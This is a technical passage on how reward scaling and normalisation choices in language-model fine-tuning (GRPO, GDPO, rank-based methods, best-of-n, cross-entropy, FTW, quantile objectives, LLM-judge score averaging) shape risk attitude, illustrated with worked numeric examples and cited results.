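Developers can also subtract each group's own mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts. Every prompt in the batch then has the same divisor, so with large batches the objective is again the average reward over prompts. However, differences in scale between prompts remain. If the scorer marks one prompt from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, the second has far more influence, whereas dividing by each group's own standard deviation would make their influence similar. In the experiments by Ge and colleagues, batch scaling performed worse than group scaling with the smaller model. With the larger model on harder problems, its performance fell between those of group scaling and no scaling.

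When a response has several rewards, such as one for correctness and one for following the required format, it matters whether they are added before or after normalising. Normalising the sum divides the whole update by one number, which preserves the best response to each prompt when the group is large and chance affects each response independently. Normalising each reward before adding divides it by its own standard deviation, which changes the rewards' relative weights and can change which response is best.

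Suppose a correct answer earns 10 and the right format earns 1. In a group of two, one response is correct but badly formatted, and the other is wrong but well formatted. Their totals are 10 and 1, so adding the rewards before normalising gives the correct response an advantage of +1. Normalising each reward before adding gives it +1 for correctness and −1 for format, a total of 0, so the two responses tie. The choice of 10 and 1 no longer has any effect, so to make correctness count more, the designer would have to apply the weights after normalising.

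Adding the rewards before normalising them also has a drawback, because the better response in a pair gets an advantage of +1 whether it is better on both correctness and formatting or on only one. Normalising each reward separately and then adding the results gives +2 to a response that is better on both.

*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately and tests the idea on models that learn to use software tools. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs.

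| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format, although its correctness reward during training was higher than with standard GRPO. This suggests that dropping the division without checking each reward is risky, but the result comes from one kind of task and small models.

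These choices are settings in TRL, a widely used training library. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation gives division by the group's standard deviation as the usual method, notes that it may introduce a difficulty bias, and explains how to switch to batch scaling or turn scaling off. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* lists group scaling and a weight of 1 for each reward as the defaults. TRL adds up the rewards before normalising and uses groups of eight by default, according to a copy of the documentation titled *grpo trainer*.

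TRL now sets β to 0 by default, which removes the penalty for departing from the reference policy, so the division can't change the balance between reward and penalty. A developer who turns the penalty back on should choose β together with the scaling method, because the same β restrains the model by different amounts under each method.

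## Methods and scores that use only the order of outcomes

With two responses per prompt, GRPO uses only the order of the rewards. Several other methods use only the order at any group size. Their results stay the same under every monotone transformation, so the designer doesn't have to choose a reward scale. But when outcomes are random, no such method can maximise expected return on every scale.

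### Ranks instead of scores

An evolution strategy trains a network without computing gradients. It makes many copies of the network with random changes to the parameters, tests each copy, and moves the parameters towards those of the copies that scored well. Many implementations weight each copy by its rank instead of its score. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) gives the weight as

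rank/N − 0.5,

where N is the number of copies and the lowest score has rank 1. Scores of 0, 4, 7 and 10 get weights of −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and the weights would be the same if the 10 were 1,000.

*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) treats invariance under order-preserving transformations as a design principle, so an algorithm should behave the same whether it minimises a function or its cube. The principle is sound if evaluating the same candidate always gives the same score, as in deterministic environments.

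Using only the order of outcomes causes problems when scores are random. An expected-return maximiser chooses gamble A on the original scale but the sure 4 after the scores are replaced by their square roots. A method that uses only the order of results makes the same choice on both scales, so it must fail to maximise the mean on at least one of them.

Hüttenrauch and Neumann (2022), in *Regret-Aware Black-Box Optimization with Natural Gradients, Trust-Regions and Entropy Control*, similarly point out that noisy tests can lead ranking-based optimisers to solutions that are poor on average, and that ranking candidates reliably requires averaging several tests of each. Their algorithm uses the scores directly. It coped with noisy scores, and in simulated robotics tasks the candidates it tried during the search were clearly better than those tried by ranking-based methods.

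Researchers who apply evolution strategies to language models sometimes use standardised scores instead of ranks. *EA4LLM* (2025) offers a choice between ranks and scores standardised the way GRPO standardises rewards. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) describes an implementation with standardised scores and typically 30 copies. Unlike ranks, standardised scores keep the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, except with two copies, as *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes.

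### Keeping the best result

Suppose a safe strategy always scores 4, while a risky one scores 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, for a mean of 3. A designer tries each strategy four times and keeps the one that produced the best single result. The designer keeps the risky strategy if it scores 10 at least once, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. This probability would be the same if its high score were 4.01 or 1,000,000.

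The table compares this rule with one that averages each strategy's results before choosing.

| Tries of each strategy | Risky one has the best result | Risky one has the higher average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 35% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 11% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1% |

More tries make the first rule worse and the second better.

Whether the first rule is a mistake depends on whether the designer will keep the winning result or rerun the strategy that produced it. A designer who can keep the result should try the risky strategy, because the best of four tries averages 7.6. If the designer reruns the strategy, the new outcome is independent of the earlier win and averages only 3.

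Best-of-n sampling keeps the result. A language model writes N responses, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) writes the probability that response y is the winner as

F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ,

where F(y) is the probability that a single response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The rewards enter this formula only through their order. If the scorer always gives the same response the same score, the winner really is the best of the N responses.

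Some developers also train the model to imitate the winners, as in RAFT. If the scores involve luck, imitating a winner means running its strategy again with new luck. Suppose a model picks each of the two strategies half the time, and the developer keeps the best of eight attempts. If the model learns to imitate the winners exactly, it uses the risky strategy 73% of the time after one round and 87% after two.

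### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method keeps a fraction of the results instead of only the best one. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of candidates from a probability distribution.
2. Score them and keep a fixed fraction with the highest scores, called the elite.
3. Refit the distribution to the elite.

*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) shows that when scores are noisy, the method optimises a quantile (the score at a given position in the distribution) instead of the mean.

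The two strategies illustrate why. Suppose half of a large batch uses each strategy, so 15% of the candidates score 10. If the elite is the top 10%, it consists entirely of risky candidates. If the elite is the top half, it includes all the 10s but fills the remaining places with safe candidates, so the risky share falls from 50% to 30%, and it falls again in each later round. The risky strategy takes over when the elite is smaller than 30% of the batch. This is exactly when the elite's percentage cutoff, applied to each strategy's scores separately, gives 10 for the risky strategy and 4 for the safe one. Goschin and colleagues also give a variant, Proportional CE, that effectively optimises the mean.

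*Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, October 2026) adapts the method to fine-tuning language models that act over many steps. Its algorithm, FTW, stores past attempts, repeatedly draws C of them at random, and trains the model to imitate the best K. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't need several attempts from the same starting point, which can be impractical when the model works on a live system.

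They prove that FTW is invariant to any strictly increasing transformation of the returns, because selection depends only on the share of stored returns that an attempt's return exceeds, with ties broken at random. In their analysis, the same holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, when the preference in each pair comes from comparing returns.

De Vries and colleagues measure risk attitude by an offset, the certainty equivalent minus the mean. For a strategy whose return follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the offset under FTW is approximately

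(μ − t)(d/√(σ² + d²) − 1),

where t and d are the mean and standard deviation of the score an attempt must beat to enter the elite. The second factor is negative, so the offset pulls the certainty equivalent towards t. For example, suppose the stored returns have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and a strategy has a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation.

| Selection rule | Average score needed | Certainty equivalent of the strategy |
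|---|---|---|
| Best 1 of 8 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| Best 1 of 4 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Best 1 of 2 (same offset as DPO) | 5 | 4.3 |
| Best 3 of 4 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Under the first two rules, training favours this strategy over a sure 5. The offset is positive only for strategies whose mean is below the score needed, so De Vries and colleagues' description of it as risk-seeking fits only those strategies. A strategy with a mean of 9 and the same spread has a certainty equivalent of about 8.4 under the first rule, so the rule is risk-averse for that strategy. The offset can't exceed the distance between μ and t, however noisy the returns. Weighting attempts by the exponential of their return instead gives an offset of σ²/2, which has no limit.

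For GRPO, the analysis gives an offset of exactly zero. It subtracts the group's mean but leaves out the division by the standard deviation, a step that can distort choices in small groups.

With only two possible returns, all these methods still rank strategies by their mean.

A test with simple choices mostly agreed with the theory. One option had a mean return of 10, and another had a mean of 0 and much noisier returns. As the noise grew, models trained with FTW and DPO drifted towards choosing at random, DPO sooner than FTW. GRPO kept choosing the better option, but only if the researchers lowered its learning rate as the noise increased. When returns were occasionally enormous, GRPO failed to find the best option, while the rank-based methods, FTW and DPO, remained stable.

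FTW also performed well with language models. On Search-R1, a question-answering task with a search tool, it answered 35.5% of questions correctly, compared with published results of 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO. On a box-pushing puzzle, it matched GRPO and PPO when it kept the best one or two of five attempts. When it kept three, its success rate peaked at about 40% and then collapsed, because the model learned to imitate failures whenever fewer than three attempts succeeded. Apart from a small penalty for formatting errors, the rewards in both tasks depended only on success or failure, so these results provide little evidence about risk attitude.

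### Maximising a quantile

An objective can also be ordinal by design, such as a quantile of the return G. The τ-quantile is the smallest x for which G is at most x with probability at least τ, and the median is the 0.5-quantile. If f is continuous and strictly increasing, the τ-quantile of f(G) is f applied to the τ-quantile of G, so applying f to the return never changes which policy has the higher τ-quantile.

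According to *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021), Chambers used this property as an axiom to characterise quantiles in 2009. *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024) interprets the axiom as requiring that the scale on which we measure outcomes not affect their relative desirability. *A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions* (2023) proves that, up to a monotone relabelling, only quantiles commute with increasing transformations in this way. In 2010 Rostek gave another set of axioms for quantiles as a decision criterion.

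The designer still chooses a risk attitude, but through τ instead of the reward scale. The safe strategy's τ-quantile is 4 for every τ. The risky strategy's is 0 when τ is at most 0.7 and 10 when τ is higher. An agent maximising the median therefore chooses the safe strategy, while one maximising the 0.9-quantile chooses the risky one.

*Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and Weng, 2016) gives an algorithm that optimizes a quantile of the outcomes and needs only a ranking of the ways an episode can end. The paper notes that a service company may care more about satisfying 99% of its customers than about average satisfaction, and that Amazon has reported using the 99.9% quantile for its cloud services. If the best achievable quantile were known, the task would be close to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a reward of 1 for ending at or above that level and 0 otherwise.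 Since it isn't known, the algorithm learns it alongside the policy, adjusting the two at different speeds.

A quantile objective ignores how good or bad the outcomes on either side of the quantile are. An agent that maximises the median is indifferent between three options:

- a sure 4,
- a 60% chance of 4 and a 40% chance of losing 1,000,
- a 60% chance of 4 and a 40% chance of winning 1,000,000.

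The agent may also abandon its plans. Suppose it maximises the 0.6-quantile, and an episode has a 30% chance of giving it 10 immediately and otherwise offers the choice between the two strategies. If it plans to take the risk, its total chance of 10 is 51%, so its 0.6-quantile is 10. If it plans to play safe, the quantile is 4. But once it reaches the choice, the risky strategy on its own has a quantile of 0, so the agent prefers to play safe. Gilbert and Weng make the agent commit to its initial plan to handle this.

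Quantiles can also jump when probabilities change slightly, which makes learning unstable. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) addresses this by averaging the quantiles over a short interval below the target. The averaging reintroduces some dependence on the reward scale, because the result depends on the gaps between those quantiles.

### Turning grades into numbers

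Some scores are ordinal from the start. A grader might rate each response from 1 to 5, where 5 is better than 4 but the scale doesn't define by how much. To train on average grades, the designer must assign each level a numerical value. If results are uncertain, the choice of values sets a risk attitude.

Suppose one response always gets a 3, while another gets a 5 with probability 0.4 and a 1 otherwise. The table shows three ways to code the levels.

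| Values of levels 1 to 5 | Sure 3 | Gamble | Chance of a 5 as good as a sure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2.6 | 50% |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 | 7 | 20% |
| 0, 8, 12, 14, 15 | 12 | 6 | 80% |

The first and third codings lead to the same choice, and the second reverses it. None of the three is neutral, because "neutral" has no meaning unless the levels have a cardinal scale.

Survey researchers face the same problem when they average answers about life satisfaction. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) describes a test for when the numbers used to code the answers don't affect which average is higher. Applied to two responses, the test compares how often each scores at or below each level. If one response does so less often at every level where they differ, it has the higher average under every increasing coding. The two responses above fail the test because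 the gamble gets a 1 more often but gets a 3 or lower less often.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also measure how far a coding departs from equal spacing by dividing the standard deviation of its gaps by its largest possible value. Equal gaps score 0, and a scale with a single jump scores 1. They asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to place the levels of a life satisfaction scale along a line. The average score was between about 0.15 and 0.20, depending on the adjustments.

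They then recoded the answers behind about 28,000 published estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing. About 25% of the results could change sign under a coding with a plausible score, and about 60% could under some increasing coding. Ratios were more sensitive to the coding than signs were. For example, the amount of income that would offset the effect of unemployment varied substantially even under plausible codings.

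The coding 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 has a score of about 0.41, well above the survey average, but a much smaller departure from equal spacing can reverse the choice between the two responses. Gaps of 0.8, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2, which score only about 0.12, make the responses equally good. Equal spacing is therefore a risky default when two options are close, although people may space life satisfaction differently from how graders space the quality of responses.

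### Averaging a model's grades

Developers often use a language model as the grader. The model assigns a probability to each possible score, and developers usually take the most likely score, the mode. *TrustJudge* (2025) criticises this for discarding information about the model's uncertainty, and uses the mean instead. Suppose scores range from 1 to 5, and one response has a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, while another has a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 1. Both have a mode of 4, but their means are 4.4 and 2.8.

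*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the mean of the judge's score distribution agreed with human preferences more often than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. The paper also tested other rules, including a risk-averse mean, which subtracts a measure of how far scores fall below the average. The probability of superiority compares how often each response would score higher if the judge drew a score for both. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of paired responses with known preferences, when the judge scored each response from 1 to 9 without explaining its reasoning first.

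| Rule | Depends on the coding? | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | No | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Median | No | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Probability of superiority | No | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Mean | Yes | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| Risk-averse mean | Yes | 88.4% | 79.9% |

The probability of superiority is almost as accurate as the mean, although it uses only the order of the scores. The mode and median do worse largely because they often produce ties. A developer who only needs to pick the better of two responses therefore loses little by avoiding a coding. (With three or more responses, though, the probability of superiority can produce circular preferences.)

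The small gain from risk aversion suggests that equal spacing wasn't quite the best coding for predicting these preferences, but it doesn't show which spacing is right for training. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that using the whole distribution usually works better than taking a single score, but the best score range varies between judges and datasets.

### Anchoring the levels with lotteries

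Graders could supply the sizes of the gaps between levels by comparing lotteries, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction. If level 1 has value 0 and level 5 has value 1, a grader who finds a certain 3 as good as a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 1 gives level 3 the value 0.6. A five-level scale needs only three such questions, one for each middle level.

A further question can check the grader's answers. If levels 3 and 4 have values of 0.6 and 0.85, the grader should find a sure 4 as good as a gamble with a 62.5% chance of a 5 and a 37.5% chance of a 3, because 0.85 lies 62.5% of the way from 0.6 to 1. A very different answer would mean that the values are unreliable, because the grader violates the axioms or finds the questions too hard. If consistent graders disagree with one another, the designer has to decide whose attitude to risk the scale should follow.
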